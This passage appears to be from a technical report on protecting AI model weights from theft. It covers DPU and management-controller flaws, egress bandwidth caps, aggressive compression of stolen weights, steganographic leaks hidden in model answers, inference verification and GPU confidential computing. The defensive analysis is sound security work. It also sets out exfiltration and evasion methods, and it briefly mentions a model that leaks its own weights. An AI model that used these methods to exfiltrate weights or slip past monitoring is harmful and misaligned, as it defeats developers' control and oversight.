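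According to NVIDIA's documentation, changes made while the card runs should not be able to interrupt or bypass the root of trust. The demonstration does not necessarily contradict this, because the UEFI check comes after the check against the chip's fuses in the boot sequence. But the firewall and Argus start even later, so an attacker who breaks the UEFI check can tamper with both.

### What an attacker gains from a DPU

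An attacker who controls the DPU can read model weights from the host's page cache, using the same access to host memory as Argus. Copying the one-terabyte example model over the link in Wahlgren and colleagues' test servers would take about 32 seconds. Security software on the host would have no process to detect.

Controlling the same DPU gives an attacker more than root on the host does. The DPU also holds the rules that decide where data can go, so the attacker could open a route out of the building. If it supplies the host with remote storage, it may hold the storage password and the encryption key. The attacker could also make Argus report no problems.

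The host's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) can limit this damage by restricting which memory a device may access. Moore notes in *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk about management controllers, that the IOMMU can still restrict DMA by a compromised controller. It could restrict a DPU in the same way, but operators who follow NVIDIA's instructions for Argus give up that protection. NVIDIA's latest guide to running Argus in zero-trust mode, published in July 2026, uses the BlueField-3, the model that Lyakhov and Michael attacked.

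Each DPU can read only its own server's memory, but an attacker who takes over the system that manages the DPUs might reach the memory of every server in the cluster. That system therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights.

A malicious card can learn about the host without reading its memory directly. In *NICraft* (2025), researchers altered a network card's firmware and used the host's normal packet handling to detect which parts of the processor's cache a program was using. They could tell when people were typing with over 96 percent precision. They also built a hidden channel between the card and a cooperating program on the host, which bypassed firewalls but carried at most 0.76 bits per second. The channel is too slow to steal weights, since copying the example model would take more than 300,000 years, but it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in six to 43 minutes, depending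 on the direction.

### Going around the DPU through the management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) can control a server from below its operating system. In work that Moore dates to 2023, NVIDIA's attack researchers examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that they found 18 vulnerabilities without source code and wrote nine working exploits, one of which worked before login. The firmware lacked several standard protections that make such attacks harder.

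The team used the BMC to get a command line on the host without a host password. They also confirmed in a test that the BMC could turn off the host's secure boot. They sent AMI detailed reports so it could fix the flaws for all its customers.

After such an attack, a DPU would still filter the host's normal network traffic, but data that leaves through the BMC's own port bypasses the DPU. Sending the example model through that port would take over two hours, which is long enough for an operator to stop the transfer if someone monitors the out-of-band network.

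Attackers have used BMC flaws outside the laboratory. In June 2025, *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (Goodin, 2025) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had warned that hackers were exploiting CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and can give an attacker complete control of a server. Researchers at Eclypsium, who discovered it, found no other BMC flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

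Few companies monitor their BMCs, so the list may be short because such attacks go undetected. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes an earlier campaign that exploited a vulnerability HP had patched four years before. The owners of the infected machines had not installed the patch.

According to TechSpot, scans by HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, found more than 86,000 BMCs with management services open to the internet, and 54 percent of these had at least one critical flaw. Among 126,761 BMCs inside company networks, the share was nearly 29 percent. runZero sells software that finds such devices, and AI factories may be better protected than the companies in its sample. Still, as many as 75,000 of the BMCs open to the internet had a login weakness that became public in 2013. NVIDIA's researchers found the same weakness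 in the firmware they studied.

Moore's newer findings also concern the BMC on the DPU. TechSpot names NVIDIA among the makers of affected systems based on OpenBMC, which is open-source BMC software. Moore lists the BlueField-3 in a table of his main results. Some technical details were still unpublished in August 2026 because runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* withheld them until manufacturers had time to respond. An attacker who controls the DPU's BMC could turn off zero-trust mode without finding a flaw in the DPU's main software.

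An intruder with root on the host might even be able to reach the DPU's BMC. Many servers let the host configure the server's BMC over an internal link that requires no password. If the BMCs share a network, the intruder could then use the server's BMC to attack the DPU's. Moore recommends blocking the internal link, putting each BMC on its own virtual network and giving every device a unique username and password. NVIDIA's sample deployment, however, uses one administrator password for the BMCs of all its DPUs.

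### Several programs on one card

Operators often want to run several services on one DPU, and these may come from different companies. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) lists firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Juniper Networks, and networking and storage software from VMware, among the products that can move to such cards. Programs on one card share its memory, caches and special circuits. If the card separates them poorly, a flaw in a minor service could let an attacker read a storage key or change the firewall.

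S-NIC, a design that Yang Zhou and colleagues at Harvard University proposed in 2024, uses hardware to separate the network programs that different customers run on the same card. The researchers described attacks on existing cards in which one customer's program could read or change another's data. They also wanted to protect these programs from the card's management software, which normally has access to everything. In S-NIC, each part of the card's memory and cache has only one owner at a time. Each program also gets its own share of the special circuits and of the connections between components, so it cannot learn about other programs by measuring delays.

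This separation can waste capacity, because a program cannot use what other programs leave idle. Some security services also need to share data. Vault, for example, relies on Argus to identify the process behind a request, so an S-NIC would need a narrow, explicit channel between the two. An S-NIC also would not fix a flaw in the firewall itself or in firmware that all the programs depend on. Operators cannot add the design to cards they already own, because it requires a new chip.

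### Components altered before delivery

A supplier or an intelligence agency might alter a DPU before the buyer installs it, which would give the attacker control of the card from the first day. Secure boot and attestation should expose altered firmware, but neither can be relied on to reveal a change to the chip's circuits. A secure boot bypass such as Lyakhov and Michael's also weakens the protection against altered firmware.

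Some operators also use the DPU to check whether other equipment is trustworthy. Armada's software checks a server's firmware, operating system image and network settings from the DPU before the server can join the cluster. If an attacker altered the DPU, a server that had also been altered could pass these checks.

Rented servers pose a similar problem, because an earlier customer may have changed them. In *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, a talk at the 2025 DEF CON security conference, Demirkapi examined companies that rent out whole GPU servers. According to a machine-written summary of the talk, he showed that a customer could plant firmware backdoors that survived reinstalling the operating system, and could take over the BMC. The next customer would receive compromised hardware with a clean operating system.

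Binarly, a firmware security company, found two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that allow similarly persistent infections. Its researcher Alex Matrosov told Ars Technica that the flaws affected large numbers of servers, including some in AI data centres. Binarly found them while examining the rest of the firmware after Supermicro had fixed an earlier flaw. An AI company that rents servers should therefore ask how the provider checks and rewrites all firmware between customers, including on the BMC and the DPU.

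### When an attacker has to break two systems

The host is still much easier to attack than the DPU. It runs the inference engine, its many libraries and whatever tools engineers install, while a DPU in zero-trust mode accepts little from the host except packets, storage requests and a limited set of commands. This narrow interface gives an attacker fewer places to search for flaws and NVIDIA fewer to check. However, the flaws of July 2026 were in this interface, so keeping it narrow reduces the risk but does not remove it.

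Manufacturers also fix flaws, sometimes before announcing them. In its current firmware series, NVIDIA lists versions before 46.3008 as affected by CVE-2025-23350. According to NVIDIA, its long-term release of October 2025 already included BlueField-3 firmware version 47.1026, so operators who had installed that release were apparently safe from this flaw at least eight months before it became public. NVIDIA supplies security fixes for its long-term releases for up to three years.

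Fixes help only after operators install them, and some arrive late. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (March 2026), a notice about CVE-2025-23299 in Dell servers, came out more than four months after NVIDIA's bulletin. In the meantime, a capable attacker can compare the old and new firmware to work out what NVIDIA changed, then attack machines that still run the old version.

Finding new flaws may also be getting easier. Moore's team used several AI models to analyse BMC firmware from 40 manufacturers and reported 123 confirmed findings. Manufacturers can use the same methods to find flaws before attackers do, but their customers then have more updates to install.

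The best argument for a DPU is that an intruder must break into the host and then the DPU. Two barriers are better than one even if both have flaws, especially against criminals who cannot afford many unknown exploits. The benefit is smaller if both have the same flaw. For example, the host and the DPU often both run Linux, though an attacker would usually have to adapt the exploit to the DPU's different processor.

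The argument fails if the attacker can compromise the DPU first. A virtual machine user might exploit the DPU directly, a thief with the management password can change its rules, and a supplier can alter it before delivery. None of them would have to break into the host as well if they had DMA access to its memory.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking into the host and, from there, a 10 percent chance of breaking into the DPU. The chance of doing both is 3 percent. If the attacker also has an independent 5 percent chance of reaching the DPU through the management network, the total chance of reaching it rises to almost 8 percent. Closing the management route would reduce that to 3 percent, while making the DPU impossible to break into from the host would reduce it only to 5 percent.

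## Limiting how much data can leave

An intruder who controls a server and its DPU still has to get about a terabyte of model weights out of the building. An egress limit slows this step by capping how much data can leave a protected area in a given time. It works whether the intruder got in through a stolen password, an unknown software flaw or a compromised DPU, as long as the weights have to leave through the capped connection. The method suits weights because they are far larger than the text a model sends to its users. It would not protect an encryption key, which is small enough to send over any usable connection almost at once.

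### How long a theft takes

The shortest time in which a thief can send the weights, in seconds, is

T = 8S / (k f B)

Here S is the size of the weights in bytes, which the 8 converts to bits, and B is the cap in bits per second. The compression factor k is the number of times smaller the thief can make the weights before sending them, and f is the share of the capped channel that the thief can use. For the example model of 1 TB and a thief who has the whole channel (f = 1), the formula gives these times:

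| Cap | Uncompressed (k = 1) | Compressed 16-fold (k = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 10 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 5.8 days |

Compression hardly matters at 800 Gb/s, because even the uncompressed weights can be transferred out before anyone could react. But at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), it cuts the transfer time from three months to less than a week.

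The cap also has to let the model's answers through. The inference server in the earlier example sends 20,000 tokens per second, or 0.8 Mb/s, so it would just fit under a 1 Mb/s cap, but a popular service would need a much higher one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits. That adds up to 3 TB a day, an average of 278 Mb/s. A thief who took over that entire channel could send out the example model in eight hours, or in 30 minutes with 16-fold compression.

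Users would then receive no answers, so a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a small part of the channel. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief controls at most 0.2 percent of the accounts and hides data in the answers those accounts receive (steganography), with one hidden bit for every ten bits of text. That makes f equal to 0.0002. Stealing the example model would then take about four and a half years, or 104 days with 16-fold compression.

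A thief can take out much more data if the output includes images and sound. By the same estimates, a user who also receives one image a day gets 51 times as much data as one who receives only text, and half an hour of speech raises this to about 1,000 times. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that assemble the final output. Operators could then tightly cap the text alone, and machines that hold no copy of the language model could produce the images and speech.

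### From a proposal to a draft standard

RAND's 2024 study listed hardware-enforced limits on output among its measures for SL4. Greenblatt (2024) argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that a commercial service might be able to operate under such a limit.

Greenblatt concludes that the number of tokens a developer's best model generates may be roughly comparable to its number of parameters. A common rule for efficient training calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If customers' use of a model grew to far more than a hundred times its training text, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training a stronger model. This reasoning allows up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, but models read many more tokens than they write, and only the written ones have to leave the building. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload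 limits*, a reply calls it a core assumption that total output and weights are of comparable size.

Greenblatt illustrates this with a future model that has 100 TB of weights and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. As plain text, the books would take up about 4,000 TB, or 40 times as much as the weights. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth as much as the weights. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how far operators can compress text. Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the post and got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

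Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that the method could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and about a 60 percent chance that it would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. In a later note he found the idea somewhat less compelling because some new models seemed to be much smaller. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size could be sent out through a 1 Mb/s cap in nine days, or in 14 hours with 16-fold compression. Reasoning models partly offset this trend because they write long intermediate text that developers usually do not send to users.

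Anthropic applied a version of this idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures, which mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. If unusual bandwidth use suggests weight theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough over time that a thief could hardly finish before being detected, even after compromising much of its systems. It gave no figure for the limits, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had forced it to find out which data was leaving its internal systems and how. In the longer accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it wrote that its first implementation of all these measures would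 "almost certainly not be perfect".

The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for hardware to cap the data that leaves a weight enclave. A weight enclave is an isolated network in one building that holds the systems with direct access to protected weights. The cap would limit a thief even if nobody noticed the attempt, whereas the approach in Anthropic's 2025 description depends on detecting unusual traffic. The draft doesn't set a figure either. Each organisation would calculate its own from the size of the model and how long it wants to delay a thief.

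Thiergart and colleagues also suggest ways to stay under the cap. An organisation could put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. A model inside the enclave could send out only a plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out. Transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media.

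### Compressing weights for theft

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but a compressed model that serves customers has to run fast and work right away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief can compress the weights as a result.

The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and matches each group to the nearest entry in a shared list of typical groups, so the thief has to send only the entry's number. It then repeats this on the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the thief uses the list to rebuild approximate weights and trains the model briefly to recover lost performance.

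The researchers tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. They compared their method with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that have to run efficiently.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Score after repair | Score with AQLM |
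|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points after repair training. That training used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text its developer had trained it on. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.52 bits, perhaps partly because it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much. At the two milder settings, the new method was about as good as AQLM.

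Brown and colleagues also claim that compression of up to 100-fold may be possible with little loss. They base this on a measurement of Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not run the compressed model on any test, and a model with close weights may still not work. They also found that larger models have lower errors at the same setting, which is suggestive, but nobody has shown this for a model of a trillion parameters.

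These factors all assume a starting size of 16 bits per parameter. The example model already uses 8, so compressing it to 1.15 bits gives a k of 7, and stealing it through a 1 Mb/s cap would take 13 days. A k of 16 would require half a bit per parameter, slightly below the lowest setting in the tests. A defender should still plan for a k of 16 or more, because compression methods will probably improve over the years a cap is in use.

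Brown and colleagues estimate how compressing the weights changes a thief's chance of being caught. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, text-only answers and the hidden channel described above. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the thief on any given day, the chance of a complete theft is 0.999 to the power of the number of days it takes. Stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days and succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. With 32-fold compression, the theft takes 188 days and succeeds 83 percent of the time. The 0.1 percent figure is a guess, and if it were 1 percent, the chance of stealing the compressed weights would fall to 15 percent.

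Compressing the weights might also reveal the theft, since it takes a lot of computing on the compromised servers. Brown and colleagues leave this out of their estimate and note that a thief could work through the weights in small portions.

They tried three defences that change the weights:

- They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model further so that its weights would be less alike and harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent, which would add about half a day at most to a theft that takes 5.8 days.
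- They changed the stored weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. In the attention layers, for example, a model uses two matrices only through their product. The server can multiply one by some matrix and the other by a matching inverse, and the product stays the same. But a thief can calculate the product too, and use it to bring the pieces back into a common form. In a test on one layer, the researchers recovered its performance after a few dozen training steps. Rebuilding the whole model this way seemed much harder.
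- They hid a watermark in the weights, a 128-bit message that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second.

Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising. It cannot prevent a theft, but an investigator who found the stolen model could learn which data centre it came from. The researchers could still read the watermark's whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. That is a weak test, because the repair training in the same paper used at least 50 million tokens. They did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose.

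### Compressing answers to tighten the cap

Defenders can use compression too. If the operator compresses answers before they leave and expands them outside the protected area, the cap can be lower with no loss to users. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Rinberg presents the work as a continuation of Greenblatt's proposal.

One way to compress answers without losing a word is for the sender and receiver to run the same small language model, which predicts each next token. The sender then needs few bits for a token to which the model assigned a high probability and more for an unlikely one. With a standard small model, real chatbot conversations shrank to 18 percent of the size of their raw token IDs. Adding small adapters trained on particular topics, and choosing among them automatically, reduced this to 10 percent,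 or roughly 1.5 bits per token. The common compression program gzip reached only 77 percent on the same measure.

The example server could then send its 20,000 tokens per second through a cap of about 30 kilobits per second (kb/s). If a thief can compress the example model 16-fold and use the whole channel, solving the formula for B gives a cap of 32 kb/s for a 180-day delay. One busy server would just fit under that cap. The service with 100 million users would still have to send about 125 gigabytes a day. A thief using that whole channel could take the example model in eight days, or in 12 hours with 16-fold compression. The method also requires the small model to make identical predictions on both sides, which current software does not guarantee because of small rounding differences.

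If an answer's exact wording doesn't need to be preserved, an operator can ask the model to rewrite it as briefly as possible and then compress the result. On competition mathematics, this reduced answers to 3 to 4 percent of their original size with little effect on accuracy.

The most radical method from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues sends only ten bits out of the protected area per answer. A weaker model outside drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a certain step is correct. The stronger model inside answers each question with one bit, and the weaker model revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the protected side can run the same weak model to generate them itself.

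The researchers used Anthropic's Haiku as the weak model and Opus as the strong one. They took problems that Opus solves and Haiku gets wrong, and counted how many Haiku got right after the ten replies. As a control, Haiku also answered its own questions.

| Test | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
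| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The paper's main claim is that ten bits recover between 23 and 72 percent of the gap between the models on easier tests and between 7 and 38 percent on harder ones. But the control showed that most of the improvement came from making Haiku check its work, and Opus added only a few percentage points on most tests. Opus was also given the correct answer before it replied, which no real service could provide. Allowing 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. All the tests had answers that a program could mark right or wrong, so they don't measure how well the method would work for essays or advice.

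Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues propose using such a protocol only for the most capable models and keeping looser limits on weaker ones. This could be a reasonable tradeoff for a model that few people use and that a state would badly want to steal, but a commercial service would lose most of what its customers pay for in the stronger model.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

Another approach reduces f, the share of the channel that a thief can use without being noticed. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) proposed measuring how predictable the outgoing text is. A language model would assign very low probability to raw weights turned into characters, which could trigger an alarm. A careful thief can avoid this by hiding the data in natural-sounding sentences.

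Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed a stricter check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a program then picks one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A second machine with the same model, seed and preceding text should nearly always pick the same token. A thief who alters the answer to carry hidden data has to choose other tokens, and comparing them with the second machine's picks will reveal the change.

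In this scheme, a gateway records each request, its answer and the random seed used to generate the answer. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample of the requests, and staff investigate any large differences from the recorded answers. Verification takes less computing time than generation because the model can process a finished text in one pass but has to write a new one token by token.

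Honest servers also get slightly different results, because processors round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. In the experiments, this meant that the verifier would accept more than one token at about 2 percent of positions. A thief can still hide data at these positions by choosing among the acceptable tokens. If there are four, the choice can carry at most two bits.

The researchers tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, they found that a thief who stayed within the accepted choices could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel, which would make a theft take at least 200 times as long. At 1 TB of outgoing text per day, stealing the example model would take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief also compressed the weights 16-fold, the theft would take about 12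 days.

This figure is a worst-case limit on what an undetected thief could send, and the researchers did not measure how often the scheme would catch a real attack. The paper also gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, the example server would produce up to 200 false alarms per second at the first rate and two at the second. An operator would have to combine evidence from many answers before acting.

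The operator must trust that the verification server and the log are sound, that the thief cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that every answer belongs to a recorded request. A capable intruder would try to undermine these conditions. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also assume that the thief has no side channel, such as the timing of the answers. The scheme allows for an inference server entirely under the thief's control, which is the case that Argus and Vault handle worst. But it would not detect a model that leaks its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the second copy would do the same.

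### What the cap does not count

The formula covers only data that leaves through the capped channel. Karvonen points out that weights can leave a data centre through its internet connection or physically, for instance on a hard drive carried out of the front door. A thief with one drive could therefore avoid a cap that would make theft over the network take 93 days. An egress limit makes physical security and staff vetting more important, and may lead an attacker who would have worked remotely to bribe someone instead.

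Every network exit has to count towards the total. If an operator caps the main connection at 1 Mb/s but forgets a 1 Gb/s port for remote management, a thief needs 2.2 hours instead of 93 days to copy out the weights. Exceptions for backups or for copying a model to another data centre create the same problem. A thief might also move the weights to a system in the building with a looser limit, so the cap has to cover every machine that can receive a copy.

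The limit has to apply to all copies of the model together. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A limit that looks strict for one server could then let the whole model out within minutes. The operator also has to count everything that crosses the connection. Greenblatt notes that a thief could hide data in the addresses and other overhead that packets carry besides the answer.

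A slow theft may still succeed if nobody detects it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues argue that a leak lasting months or years may be harmless, because the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. This assumption is reasonable if the thief is a commercial rival, but weaker if the model could help someone build weapons, since that ability would remain dangerous after better models had appeared.

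Some attacks need very little bandwidth. An intruder could run the model inside the data centre without the developer's monitoring and send out only the answers. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than losing the weights but still a serious problem. An intruder could also steal the code and research notes behind a model, which are far smaller than its weights. A thief who had already obtained an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere would need only the encryption key, and a 256-bit key would pass through a 1 Mb/s cap in less than a thousandth of a second.

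### Where to enforce the cap

A cap also fails if the intruder can raise it. The operator can enforce the cap at four places, which differ in what data is counted and how an intruder could change the cap.

| Enforced by | Traffic it limits | What an intruder needs to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host | That server's | Root access to the host |
| The DPU | What passes through that DPU's ports | A flaw in the DPU, or access to its management |
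| A switch at the exit | All servers behind the switch | A flaw in the switch, or access to its management |
| A physically slow link | Everything that uses the link | Access to the building |

Software can limit outgoing data precisely. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cloud company Snowflake controls outgoing traffic from programs that its customers run. A small program in each server's kernel delays packets to keep traffic within 2 percent of the set rate. Snowflake does this to share bandwidth fairly, not to protect model weights. The designers assume that an attacker may take over a server, so separate machines recheck whether each destination is allowed. But they place the bandwidth limit on the server itself, where an intruder who controls the kernel could remove it. An operator who wanted to protect weights would have to enforce the rate on the separate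 machines as well.

A DPU in zero-trust mode prevents the host from changing the limit and can cap each server at the rate it normally sends. Operators would still have to add up the caps across all servers. If 1,000 DPUs each allow 1 Mb/s, a thief who controls all the servers can send 1 Gb/s in total and copy out the example model in about two hours. The thief could also use any port that bypasses the DPU.

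A switch at the building's exit can limit the total amount of data leaving, and an intruder who had broken into the servers would still have to reach the switch. But the switch also runs software, and administrators can change its configuration over the network. If the same staff accounts manage the DPUs and the switch, an intruder could remove both limits with one stolen password.

An intruder cannot speed up a physically slow link by changing a setting. An ordinary serial connection of 115,200 bits per second would take more than two years to carry the example model, or 50 days with 16-fold compression. The operator can still have a fast connection for incoming data if its hardware cannot send anything the other way. But the operator cannot raise the outgoing limit either, so a sudden rise in demand would mean slower answers until someone installed another link, and a large legitimate transfer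 would have to go out on a drive. These drawbacks rule out a slow link for most public services today, but a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research could work behind one.

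## Encrypting weights while the model is running

Confidential computing encrypts and isolates a program's memory. It is meant to stop an intruder on the host from reading the weights, whereas an egress limit slows a thief who can already read them. Hardware makers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). On a server, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. The hypervisor can start and stop this virtual machine but cannot read its memory.

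Confidential computing and DPU isolation protect different things from different people.

| | DPU isolation | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The data-centre operator's rules and passwords | A program and the data it uses, including weights |
| From whom | Anyone who controls the host | Anyone who controls the host, including the operator |
| What it leaves open | Weights in host and GPU memory | Theft by someone who controls the protected program |

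A laboratory that owns its servers can use both. On rented servers, the DPU normally belongs to the cloud company, so it gives the laboratory no protection from that company.

### How encrypted weights reach the accelerator

Suppose a laboratory stores the one-terabyte example model on a cloud company's disks in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a key server of its own. Loading the model then takes seven steps:

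1. The cloud company's hypervisor starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system has, and computes hashes of the software that the machine starts with.
2. The hypervisor assigns a GPU to the virtual machine. The GPU has started in confidential mode, in which it blocks the host from the protected part of its memory.
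3. The virtual machine does not yet trust the GPU. It opens an encrypted session with it and, as *PAL*M* (2026) describes, must get a signed report from the GPU to confirm that it has the expected configuration.
4. The virtual machine also asks the processor for a signed report, called a quote, that contains the software hashes. It adds its own public key and a random number that the key server has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
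5. The key server checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers' keys, and compares the hashes with its list of approved software and firmware.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.
7. The virtual machine reads the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in its protected memory. The GPU driver encrypts them again for the journey to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival and can start to compute.

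The cloud company handles the weights only in encrypted form. The laboratory's control over them depends on the key server's list of approved software, which the laboratory must update with every new version of the inference engine. Anyone who can edit the list could approve a program that copies the weights. Once the server has released a key, it cannot take the key back and can only refuse later requests. The key server therefore needs at least as much protection as the weights, though it is easier to protect than a GPU cluster because it is small and answers few requests.

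### What each generation of accelerator protects

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs and extended it in Blackwell and Rubin, the two generations that followed.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the host's processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | Protected, according to NVIDIA |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Protected for 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA |
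| GPU memory | Closed to other software, not encrypted | Closed to other software; sources disagree about encryption | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

On Hopper, a model that needs several GPUs gets weaker protection. The eight-GPU mode leaves out encryption between GPUs to improve performance, according to a machine-written summary on NVIDIA's announcement of the mode. Blackwell restores that encryption for up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA. Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory in total, so the example model fits.

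Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it does, but the researchers could not test this because cloud companies did not yet offer Blackwell in confidential mode. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both Hopper and Blackwell hold the weights unencrypted in GPU memory and only control who may read them, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what Blackwell encrypts includes only the links and the command channel. A defender should assume that the weights are unencrypted there. Encrypting them would make no difference against an intruder who works through software, because the GPU blocks unauthorized reads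 either way. It would matter against someone who can attach equipment to the chip, though GPU memory is harder to tap than the host's plug-in memory modules because it is in the same package as the processor.

For the newest generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. At the memory sizes GIGABYTE lists, such a rack would have about 20 TB of GPU memory, enough for the 14 TB training snapshot of the example model. NVIDIA claims the rack runs nearly as fast as an unprotected one. The encryption has to keep up with faster links, since VentureBeat lists 3.6 TB per second of link bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, twice as much as for Blackwell.

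### What the protection costs in speed

NVIDIA says that models in confidential mode reach up to 98 percent of their normal speed. Two groups outside the company have measured the slowdown, and their results range from almost nothing to more than a third.

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, which Mozilla owns, tested one H100 rented from Google. Throughput for two models was 15.0 and 17.5 percent lower in confidential mode than at normal speed. They report the gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they calculate them as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on between runs. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they also published the large ones.

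| Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% |
| One H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |
| One B200, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| One B200, modified software | Usually under 2%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, same model, short answers | 14.4% |
| Eight B200s, training in 16-bit precision | 10 to 12% |
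| Eight B200s, training in 8-bit precision | About 20% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it does slow communication, including between the host and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the host takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and an inference engine may send about 180 commands for each step of text generation. In a simplified test, this lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single command, the step took 2.6 milliseconds even in confidential mode.

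Standard software on a single B200 has another problem. It normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU computes the next one, but in confidential mode the copy blocks everything else, so the GPU waits. Asad and Grunseid recovered most of the lost capacity by moving the copying to a separate worker. Widely used engines did not yet include this change, so an operator who just switches on confidential mode may lose a third of a GPU's capacity.

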